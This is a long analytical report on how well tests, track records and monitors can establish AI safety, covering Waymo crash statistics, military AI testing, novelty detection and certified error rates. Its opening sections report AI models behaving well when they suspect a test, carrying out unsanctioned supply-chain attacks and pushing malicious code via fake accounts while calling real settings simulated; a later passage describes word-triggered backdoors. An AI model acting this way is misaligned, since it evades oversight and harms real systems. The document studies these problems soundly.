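Suppose one model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 30% of the rest. Its measured misbehavior rate is 3%, the same as that of a second model that never suspects a test and misbehaves in 3% of runs. In real use, if neither model suspects a test, the first would misbehave ten times as often as the second. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 3% more precisely without revealing this difference.

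The results show signs of both errors. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the simulator had fabricated results, so its 32% attack rate may be too high. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) nonetheless reports a higher rate of such attacks than for earlier OpenAI models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later and better-behaved models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better training.

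XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a disagreement between the institute and the company. Anthropic has some evidence that training matters. It trained Mythos 5 without a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because employees found the resulting version more usable. It now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But Anthropic measured this in simulated scenarios too, so the extra training might also have made the model better at recognizing simulations.

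Testers cannot simply discard the runs in which a model calls its surroundings fake. In the company's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they described the setting as simulated, which it was. Mythos 5 wrongly gave the same justification on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for the share of internal working traffic in which its models showed signs of treating their surroundings as a simulation. They advise testers to count bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are not real.

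The conditions in July were unusual. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, and it considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for an attack. Anthropic is assessing its own product, but its September account was less flattering than its July one, and AISI separately reached similar conclusions. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI is also sharing its records with METR. Neither review's results appear to be public yet.

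More realistic tests would give models fewer signs that they are being tested, but the most realistic tests are connected to real systems, as AISI's was in July. The institute now requires testers to justify any internet access, and it ran its follow-up experiments entirely in simulation.

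## What tests and operating records can prove

Even if testers overcome that problem, and an agent behaves in their simulation exactly as it would in real use, they still have to decide how many clean runs are enough. An agent that attacks in 1 run out of 50, on average, has about a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs without attacking anyone, so 100 clean runs don't prove that an agent is harmless.

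### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

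p ≈ 3 / n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the limit is about 3%. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 30,000 raises the limit to 1.6 in 10,000, and a test that allows for one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the 1 in 10,000 claim.

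The imaginary weapon detector described earlier had an advertised false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but its developers tested it on only 1,000 harmless objects. If none of them triggered an alarm, the test would support an upper limit of 0.3% on the false-alarm rate. In a school district whose cameras record 10 million objects, that limit would allow up to 30,000 false alarms, compared with 100 in the earlier table. To support the advertised rate, the developers would need to test about 300,000 harmless objects without a false alarm.

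The rule also applies only if the trials are independent, so 30,000 frames from one video do not count as 30,000 trials. Testers have to recognize every failure and draw cases from the conditions of use, in the proportions in which they will occur. The system must stay the same, so strictly, each software update resets the count to zero unless someone can show that the update did not affect the behavior in question.

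### Claims too strong to test

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can confirm the reliability of life-critical software by testing it. A common requirement for airliners is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

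Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams each write a version of a program and the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Showing that the versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as showing that the whole system almost never fails. A vendor who multiplies the error rates of two AI models to get a tiny combined rate is also assuming, without testing, that the models fail independently.

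*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied similar statistics to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher, its owner would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The figure again follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

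Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over the distance and have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, because testers would need to record about 96 deaths.

Crashes of all kinds are much more common than deaths, so comparing crash rates takes fewer miles than comparing death rates. In an exchange between safety engineers in 2016, Peter Bishop read from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, added that the miles must cover "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles.

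### What untested conditions add

Thomas's condition matters a great deal. Let e be the limit on a system's error rate in the tested conditions, and w the share of real cases that fall outside them. The tests contain no information about those other cases, so as far as the tests go, the system could get all of them wrong:

overall error ≤ (1 − w) × e + w

If e is 1% and w is 5%, the limit is 0.95% + 5%, or 5.95%, and more trials of the old kind barely reduce it.

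| Clean trials in tested conditions | Limit on error there | Limit on overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

A few trials of the missing kind help much more. Thirty error-free trials, drawn at random from the untested cases, lower the limit on the error rate there to about 10%. Together with the original 300 trials, they give an overall limit of 1.45%, though the chance that both limits hold is only guaranteed to be at least about 90%. But testers can sample the missing cases only if they know what those cases are.

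The 5.95% is a worst case, not a forecast. A detector may work well in fog that nobody tested, and engineers may have good reasons to expect this, but the claim then depends on those reasons rather than on the test results. The share w is also usually a guess, and an opponent, if there is one, can partly control it. If a buyer wants an overall error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the tests alone cannot establish it once more than 1 case in 10,000 falls outside them, even if the system never errs on the kinds of cases they cover. Statistical methods that certify a confidence threshold have the same limit, because they assume that cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases.

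### Waymo's 271 million miles

A good argument for relying on track records is that they count what happens in use, so no one has to guess which conditions matter. A self-driving car on real streets encounters roadworks and careless pedestrians as often as they occur there, without anyone having to list them.

The best record of this kind belongs to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

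| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 |
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% fewer | 357 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% fewer | 87 |

The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police records and traffic counts in the same counties, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

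Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, checked the comparison in a different way. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the written accounts of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Because companies have to report scrapes that a driver would ignore, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met or might have met this standard over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

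The Institute's president said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to new cities or to other companies, most of which publish little or nothing about their mileage. They add that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate does not make a car "safe". Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

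Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers where they now operate, and these objections only limit how far that finding extends. Understanding AI, a newsletter, examined Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over a period of months. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off, not a software mistake. The cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so the safety record reflects the work of both the cars and the staff.

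### Rare situations inside a good average

Waymo had no serious crashes in three cities, so it reports a 100% reduction in each. The rule of three estimates how high the true crash rate in each city could plausibly be.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper limit on serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
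| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The clean record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, and the one in Austin is just enough to support that conclusion. In Atlanta, though, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same clean record. The average across all five cities makes it likely that the cars are safer in Atlanta too, assuming Atlanta resembles the others.

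Small counts can also make a system look worse than it is. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed 3% more often than human drivers in Austin, based on two crashes. With so few crashes, the true rate could have been anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. They also found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, based on three crashes. Waymo's newer and larger record has 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

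Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the company says it still cannot draw statistically significant conclusions about fatal crashes. Human drivers in the IIHS data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly six over Waymo's distance. A fleet with the same risk would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even a count of two would not quite establish an improvement at 95% confidence.

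An average can also hide a situation that the cars always handle badly. Suppose an event occurs once in 100 million miles and always causes a serious crash. Waymo's cars would have met it about three times, and it would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles. If the event became 100 times as common, it would add one crash per million miles, nearly five times the human rate from all causes. For example, none of the five cities has much snow, so the record doesn't show how well the cars would drive in it.

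Cars that run the same software are also likely to fail together. If a blackout turns off every traffic light in a city, a thousand cars that respond badly count as only one piece of evidence about how the software handles blackouts. Blackouts and stopped school buses have both caused problems for Waymo, but they have little effect on a crash rate per mile.

The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. This is fair, but it means that today's version has driven only part of the 271 million miles. Before each release, Waymo uses other tests and a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether the new version is safe enough.

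### Why wars and elections leave no such record

Driving safety is unusually easy to measure because millions of similar trips take place every week, serious crashes are hard to miss, and police have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades. Other road users may be careless, but they rarely try to make the software fail.

War has almost none of these features. Someone has to investigate the site of a strike to find out whether it hit the right target, and the site may be in enemy territory. Militaries publish no error rate for human planners that could serve as a benchmark. An enemy who learns which signs the software looks for will change them. Even if all of the first 3,000 strikes on Iran had hit correct targets, the rule of three would only have supported an upper limit of 1 error in 1,000. That limit also assumes the strikes were independent, but one outdated database can cause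 many errors at once. The next war may also be in a different country with different buildings.

A chatbot answers far more questions about voting than an air force chooses targets, but most of its answers are repeats, which add little evidence about new questions. If it gives 100,000 correct answers to the same 200 questions, and always answers a given question the same way, it has passed about 200 independent trials. The upper limit on its error rate for new questions of that kind is then about 1.5%, not the 0.003% that 100,000 independent trials would give. A single wrong deadline could mislead everyone in a state who asks about it. Nobody records which voters stayed at home because of a wrong answer, so most errors never enter the record. Some of the rules will also have changed by the next election, so answers that were correct in this one may be out of date.

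### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

Without an operating record, a military has to rely more on tests. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains how to conduct them. It acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because the inputs vary in too many ways and the outputs are hard to predict.

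Testers usually measure an aircraft's performance at selected speeds and altitudes and estimate the values in between. This works because performance mostly changes smoothly, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. With machine learning, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output, and no theory predicts where. Standard test designs therefore make such systems look more predictable than they are.

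The Department of Defense wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. It says traditional test designs may be enough for the average, but that testers measuring the worst case should search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. This is a sensible division, but an adversarial search can show only that a failure exists, not how often it will occur, because the testers did not choose the cases at random. For the same reason, the rule of three does not apply if they find no failures, and they have learned only that this search found none within its budget.

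Testers are also supposed to check the data, including whether they cover the whole mission, are statistically representative of it, and are correctly labeled. The officials recommend a "data card" that records where the data came from and when. If the target database had had a similar record and commanders had heeded it, they would have noticed the age of the entry at Minab.

Another task is to check that developers are pursuing the right goal. In the officials' example, a contract rewards the maker of a chemical-weapons detector for catching as many attacks as possible. The maker then penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be useful to troops. The same could happen with a school's gun detector if the buyer judges it only by how many guns it catches.

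The officials say that testing of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, is still at an early stage. Testers may have to find out how well a model performs its assigned task and which other tasks it can be trusted with, since people will try it on those too.

Two years earlier, the US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) had found larger gaps. It reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing, acquiring and sustaining AI. The Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, in which ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions, had not yet published formal department-wide guidance on AI. Those tests had also become harder to distinguish from the earlier ones that engineers run during development, because developers keep retraining AI models after troops begin to use them.

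The committee was certain that models in service would meet conditions absent from their training data. It examined tools for testing models, and found that one company working on Project Maven had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. But these tools measured how accurate models were in isolation, mostly on images, and not how well the larger systems containing them performed. For systems that can contribute to lethal force, the committee agreed with Pentagon test officials that every substantial update should pass an operational test before troops receive it. That requirement is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of their release.

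The 2025 guidebook filled part of the gap in guidance, but the Pentagon then cut the number of people who oversee tests. MIT Technology Review reported in June 2025 that Hegseth had ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to about 45. He called the functions he was cutting redundant. A smaller office can still enforce good rules, but the committee's advice to test every substantial update would give it more work.

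### Benchmark averages for open-ended conversation

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input "sampled from a given distribution". An accuracy figure therefore has no definite meaning unless the distribution is specified. A tester of driverless cars can say what a random mile in Phoenix is, but it is much less clear what a random conversation with a chatbot would be.

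A benchmark's author sets the mix of cases by choosing the questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot correctly answers 98% of questions about long-settled voting rules and 70% of questions about recently changed ones. Its overall score could fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the share of each kind.

| Share of questions about changed rules | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
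| 10% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 72.8% |

All three averages describe the same chatbot. A larger benchmark with the same mix would make the average more precise but no more relevant to a state that has just rewritten its election law.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that, for open-ended conversation, past chats alone cannot establish the right mix of test questions, so the average result over a mix is a guarantee only if someone can justify the assumptions behind it. A mathematician can always assign a probability to every possible input, but future users may not follow those probabilities. A new version of the chatbot or its app can change the questions as well as the answers. Neither the size of a dataset nor its demographic balance is enough to justify the mix. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of software for detecting pneumonia on X-rays, which worked better in some hospitals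 than others and may have used signs of which hospital an image came from.

AI companies can sample their logs of real conversations, and a random sample from last month gives a meaningful error rate for last month. That rate is less reliable as a forecast, because the questions people ask can change quickly. The share of US conversations with Claude that concerned elections rose about tenfold between early October and Election Day, so even a perfect sample from the earlier period would have contained few of the questions that mattered most. Driving records don't guarantee future performance either, but they are a much better guide to it.

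Mukundan and colleagues accept that a narrower task may make it possible to justify a distribution. They want regulators to require stated limits on a system's tasks, users, languages, tools and model versions, with evidence that the tests match those limits. Where no distribution can be justified, they suggest testing particular scenarios and making narrower claims. For example, an election office could offer a chatbot that gives approved answers to 200 common questions and refers all other questions to staff. Testers could check all 200 answers against current law, in every language the office uses, and repeat the check whenever the law or the model changes.

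## Whether safety cases and monitoring can cover untested conditions

Suppose an election office builds a chatbot with 200 approved answers, which matches each voter's question to one of them or passes it to staff. Lawyers can check every answer, but the software may still pick the wrong one, voters may ask about something nobody expected, and a court may change a rule during early voting. Tests run before voting starts cannot rule out these problems. Safety engineers deal with such gaps by writing down the assumptions behind their evidence and then watching for signs that those assumptions no longer hold.

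### A safety case for one chatbot

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose one top-level claim for every US military AI system, which is that it will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks" as long as people use it within stated limits. No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide what is unacceptable. A small safety case for the chatbot, with invented details, might look like this:

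| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Through Election Day, at most 1% of the chatbot's answers are wrong |
| Operating domain | Typed questions in English or Spanish about this state's November election |
| Evidence | Lawyers checked all 200 answers on September 1; the chatbot made no mistakes on 300 random questions from the last election's log |
| Assumptions | Voters ask much the same questions as last time; the law stays the same; the software stays the same |
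| Monitors | A novelty score for each question; a clerk who follows new laws and rulings; an alert when the software version changes |

Three hundred questions without a mistake support the 1% limit by the rule of three, provided all the assumptions hold. Each assumption needs its own monitor. A court ruling does not change how voters word their questions, so the novelty score would stay low and only the clerk could catch the change in the law. If the office forgets to list an assumption, such as that each message contains only one question, probably nobody will check whether it holds.

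Kapusta and colleagues make assurance depend on this upkeep. Operators have to keep revalidating the system, either at intervals or after a change.

Safety cases have failed before. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway". Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a model before anyone uses it. Independent testing helps, but testers who work from the developer's list of assumptions may overlook the same things the developer did.

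### Where the gaps lie

Hodge and colleagues describe the problem as nested regions. The largest, W, is everything the system could encounter. C, the operating domain, lies inside W. M is the model's approximation of C, and it leaves parts of C uncovered because the training data there were sparse or wrong. M also contains regions, labelled B, where the data were adequate but the model still learned the wrong thing.

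| Where the input falls | Road-sign reader built for Europe | Election chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Outside C | A Chinese sign | A question about another state's election |
| In C but outside M | A rare European sign with few training images | A voter with no street address asks where to register |
| In B | A sign the model failed to learn because of its training settings | The chatbot confuses the deadlines for requesting and returning a mail ballot, despite many examples |

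A novelty score should be high for most inputs outside C and for many in C's thinly covered parts. It helps much less in B, because those inputs resemble the training data. Hodge and colleagues note that a separate program wrapped around the model can also look for familiar inputs that cause errors, but such programs often work with only one model.

The regions classify only inputs, so they also leave out concept shift, where the right answer for the same input changes. An out-of-date record like the one for the school at Minab can be an entirely familiar input and still lead to a wrong answer.

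C is as large as W for a car meant to drive itself anywhere. It is similarly large for a chatbot that accepts any question, which is one reason for the office to keep its list short.

### How software detects unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection, the usual name for novelty scoring, has three steps:

1. **Score the input.** A simple method, from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, uses the highest probability that the classifier gives to any category, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. Other methods measure the distance to the training examples, or compress the input, rebuild it and measure how much the copy differs.
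2. **Set a threshold.** Developers score familiar inputs that they kept out of training and choose a threshold that, say, only 5% of them exceed.
3. **Act on the result.** Above the threshold, the system passes the case to a person, switches to a simpler procedure or stops.

Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 questions in a day, 100 of them outside its operating domain, and the detector catches 80 of those. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Staff then receive 575 questions, of which about 14% are outside the domain, and the detector misses 20 that are. An office could probably accept that, since a false alarm takes a clerk only a few minutes.

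Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a detector by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than ask for a "robust" one. But the developers choose the unfamiliar inputs used to measure the detection rate. A detector that catches every question about cooking may miss most questions about the neighboring state's election, which look almost the same as the familiar ones.

Errors in the training labels make detection worse too. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 methods, many of which could not separate new kinds of input from familiar inputs that the classifier had misclassified. The chatbot should send both to staff anyway, but an engineer trying to repair the system would need to tell them apart.

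### Why no detector works in every case

Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, that no training method can guarantee a good detector of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if the two kinds of input may overlap. A method would meet their standard if, given enough examples, its error came arbitrarily close to the lowest that any detector of the permitted kind could achieve, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turned out to be.

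For example, the state's own voters ask "Where do I vote?", and people who live across the state line may ask it too. The detector should accept the question if 10% of the people who type it live in the other state, but reject it if 90% do. The training data contain only questions from the state's own voters, so they are the same in both cases. The method therefore produces the same detector, which is wrong in one of them.

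Fang and colleagues proved that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, learning is impossible for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. With extra assumptions, learning can be possible, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and the family of detectors can sort them in practically any way. It can also be possible when there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar cases and, for each distribution, a single detector is close to the best on both the familiar cases and every permitted kind of unfamiliar case.

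Detectors can still be useful, but a good result on one collection of unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee a good result on another. The election office could avoid most of this problem by replacing the text box with a menu of its 200 questions, but no similar change would limit what appears in front of a camera over a school door.

### Whether a high score predicts errors

Unfamiliar inputs matter to an operator mainly because the system may get them wrong. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, tested whether a score computed only from unlabelled inputs could predict errors. On a dataset of public debate about climate, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error up to six years later, where 1 would mean that both rose in exactly the same order. Declining to answer when the score was high cut error by 28%.

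This result is encouraging, but it comes from one dataset, and Nguyen and colleagues' monitor barely reacted when accuracy collapsed. The two results are compatible because new arguments in a public debate usually bring new words, so the inputs change along with the right answers, while Nguyen and colleagues changed only the right answers. An election office would face both situations, since a new voting method brings new vocabulary but a new deadline may not.

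Shakhovska and colleagues also proved a limit on testing before use. For example, two versions of a chatbot could be identical except that one ignores the word "recount" and the other gives it enormous weight. If the word never appears in the test questions, both versions produce the same outputs, so they score the same on accuracy, calibration and every other measure computed from those outputs. But the second version fails when thousands of voters type "recount" after a close election.

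The proof shows only that such pairs can exist, not that they are common, though a deliberately planted backdoor works this way. To tell the versions apart beforehand, a tester has to examine the model's internals, such as how strongly each feature affects its output. A public body that reaches a model only through a vendor's interface cannot do that, so Shakhovska and colleagues suggest audits by the vendor or by a third party with access. The theorem does not cover monitors that run during use. Such a monitor could react when an unfamiliar word suddenly appears in thousands of questions, so there is good reason to have one even after thorough testing.

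### What it costs to certify a system's answers

Selective prediction uses a confidence score to decide which cases the system answers. To guarantee that, say, at least 90% of its answers are right, testers check a sample of them, calculate the highest error rate consistent with the mistakes they find, and issue the guarantee if that rate is below 10%. A system that meets the 90% target can still fail this test because the sample is too small.

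*Available Guardrails* (September 2026) calculates the sample size that gives such a system an 80% chance of passing while keeping the overall chance of wrongly certifying any group below 5%.

| Groups, each with its own guarantee | True error rate | Answers to check per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

Each of the fifty tests may use only a fiftieth of the 5% allowance, so each test is stricter and needs more checked questions per group. A true error rate close to the limit raises that number much more, because it takes a huge sample to tell 9% from 10%. The study gives 600 questions per group for 500 groups, so certifying each of the chatbot's 200 answers separately would take between 90,000 and 120,000 checked questions. A small office might never collect enough, because hardly anyone asks about some of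 the topics.

An office can merge groups so that it needs fewer checks, but if it merges English and Spanish questions, good results in English can hide bad ones in Spanish. The researchers tried merging on a dataset with 18 named topics. When they didn't allow merging across topics, the share of requests the system could answer under a guarantee fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six of the 18 topics had any certified answers.

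Choosing the best grouping is also hard. A planner that knew the error rates exactly could raise the certified share by an average of 15.7 points over a simple method that balances group sizes, but one that estimated the rates from data gained only 0.5 points. In a related experiment, using one set of data to propose groupings and another to choose among them raised the gain to 6 points.

The study also measured how much four kinds of system could do under a guarantee:

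| Task | One guarantee, 80% right | One guarantee, 90% right | Separate guarantees for each group, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing software tools for an agent | 79% of cases | 17% | 9% |
| Moderating comments | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| Classifying skin lesions | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Recommending films | 65% | 32% | 4% |

These models are small or old (the agent uses a 14-billion-parameter language model), so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. But the pattern is likely to persist, because a stricter target always removes some of the cases a system can answer.

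### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods give a related guarantee with a simpler proof. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check medical summaries written by a language model. A second model scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the software flags low-scoring sentences for a clinician. The aim is for at most 15% of summaries to contain an invented claim that the software failed to flag.

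Suppose developers have 99 summaries in which they already know the invented claims, and at a given threshold the software misses one or more claims in k of them. They then add the next patient's summary to the pile and assume the worst, that the software misses a claim there too. That makes k + 1 failures in 100. If the new summary comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being a failure is at most

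(k + 1) / 100

The threshold is acceptable if this is 15% or less, which allows 14 failures among the 99. The argument works for any model, however bad, but only if the new summary is interchangeable with the old ones. It also guarantees only an average failure rate, so the rate could be 5% for most patients and 60% for a small group.

Certificates for selective prediction also hold only if the calibration data resemble the requests received in use. When out-of-scope requests became more common in *Available Guardrails*, the repair described earlier relied on the exact new mix of requests, which an operator would not normally know. When the researchers estimated the mix instead, the share of right answers recovered only to 86.7%, below the study's usual 90% target, with 68.7% of requests answered. Such shifts can occur even when the world has not changed. In one of the public datasets used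 in the study, 18% of the official test requests were out of scope, compared with 6% in the pool used for calibration.

### Thresholds that still worked on other documents

Bedi and colleagues report a more hopeful result for software that checks summaries for invented claims and omissions of important facts. It aims to miss no more than 15% of those omissions on average. They set its thresholds on each of five collections, which ranged from chest X-ray reports to biomedical articles, and applied them unchanged to the other four. The miss rate stayed within 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

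The thresholds had a wide safety margin because the software's developers required 95% confidence that the limit would hold. On the collections used to set the thresholds, the software failed to flag only 2% to 10% of omissions. The wide margin gives clinicians more to read. In the three collections with the longest documents, the software selected 62% to 72% of all source sentences for them to review.

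The check for invented claims had a smaller margin for error. When the researchers set its threshold on short hospital discharge summaries and applied it to long ones, the failure rate rose to 17.5%. A longer summary gives the software more chances to miss an invented claim. If it had a 1% chance of missing one in each sentence, independent of the other sentences, it would fail on 9.6% of ten-sentence summaries and 18.2% of twenty-sentence ones.

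An election office could get the same kind of margin by setting a stricter threshold than its tests require and sending more questions to staff. That would help with moderately unfamiliar questions but not with a changed deadline. The medical study did not test that kind of change, since it changed the documents but kept the same task.

The 15% also depends on who decides what counts as an omission. The researchers used labels from GPT-5 and compared them with the judgments of two clinicians. On 15 conversations between doctors and patients, the software left 6.7% of omissions unflagged according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other.

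### Models that guess

A chatbot that writes its own answers needs to decline when it does not know. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that the models it tested often gave a wrong answer instead. In a hypothetical example, two models each know the answers to 60% of voters' questions. The first answers 60% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines the others, so 29% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second answers only 5% of the remaining questions wrongly and declines the others, so 3.2% of its answers are wrong. The second model is much safer for a public office, although both know the same amount.

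Developers can add a confidence threshold of their own, but it may stop working when they change the instructions. Yorke tested a rule that sent an output to a human reviewer if the model's probability for its topic label was below 0.99. With the default instructions, the rule flagged 36.0% of the questions to prime ministers, and accuracy was 83.6% on the rest, compared with 69.6% on all the questions. With instructions to reason step by step first, the same rule flagged 0.9%, and accuracy on the rest was barely higher than on all the questions. Across all eight set-ups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

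Part of this may be an artifact, because the software may read the probability before the final answer when the model reasons first. But an agency could easily make the same mistake without seeing an error message, and it would then have a review procedure but almost nothing to review.

### Right answers that come late or never

Input monitors cannot detect every change, so somebody has to keep checking outputs against the right answers, and small samples reveal problems slowly. Suppose the election office checks 100 random answers a week, and the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 4.5%. An alarm set to sound at six or more errors would give a false alarm in about 1.6% of normal weeks. After the increase, it would sound in only about 30% of weeks, so there is a 25% chance that four weeks would pass without an alarm, by which time early voting could be over.

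The monitor in *Available Guardrails* was also slow. It checked 5% of traffic against correct answers. When 2.5% of the system's confident, correct outputs turned into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. Over 100,000 questions, a change of that size could produce up to 2,500 extra wrong answers.

Delay in getting the correct answers adds to this. If they take 90 days to arrive and the monitor then needs 28 days of them, a fault that causes 25 extra errors a day will have caused about 2,950 before anyone notices. Solozobov's figures for consumer credit, where the wait is one to three years, are far worse.

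In other cases nobody learns the right answer, and these cases are not a random selection. Staff answer the questions the chatbot passes on, but normally nobody checks the ones it answered itself, where the harmful errors are. Welfare investigators mostly learn the right answers for applications a model flagged. The remedy is to check a random sample of the rest. If a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 applications, and investigators check 300 of the remaining 9,000 at random and find nothing wrong, the model has probably missed no more than about 90.

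When the law changes, a clerk can compare the approved answers with the new rule on the day it takes effect, so the office does not have to wait for voters to make mistakes. This is cheaper and faster than any statistical monitor, but it works only if someone keeps an authoritative source up to date.

### What UK and EU rules require

Yorke analyzed 37 UK and EU documents that were current in late October 2026. Besides testing before use, both the UK and EU documents call for organizations to monitor AI outputs, retest after changes and have people review high-stakes cases, but they leave most of the details open.

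The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to set suitable measures and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, but doesn't specify the numbers. The UK government's AI Playbook tells public bodies to find objective measures. A UK testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. An election chatbot could meet that requirement while misinforming almost one in five voters who use it.

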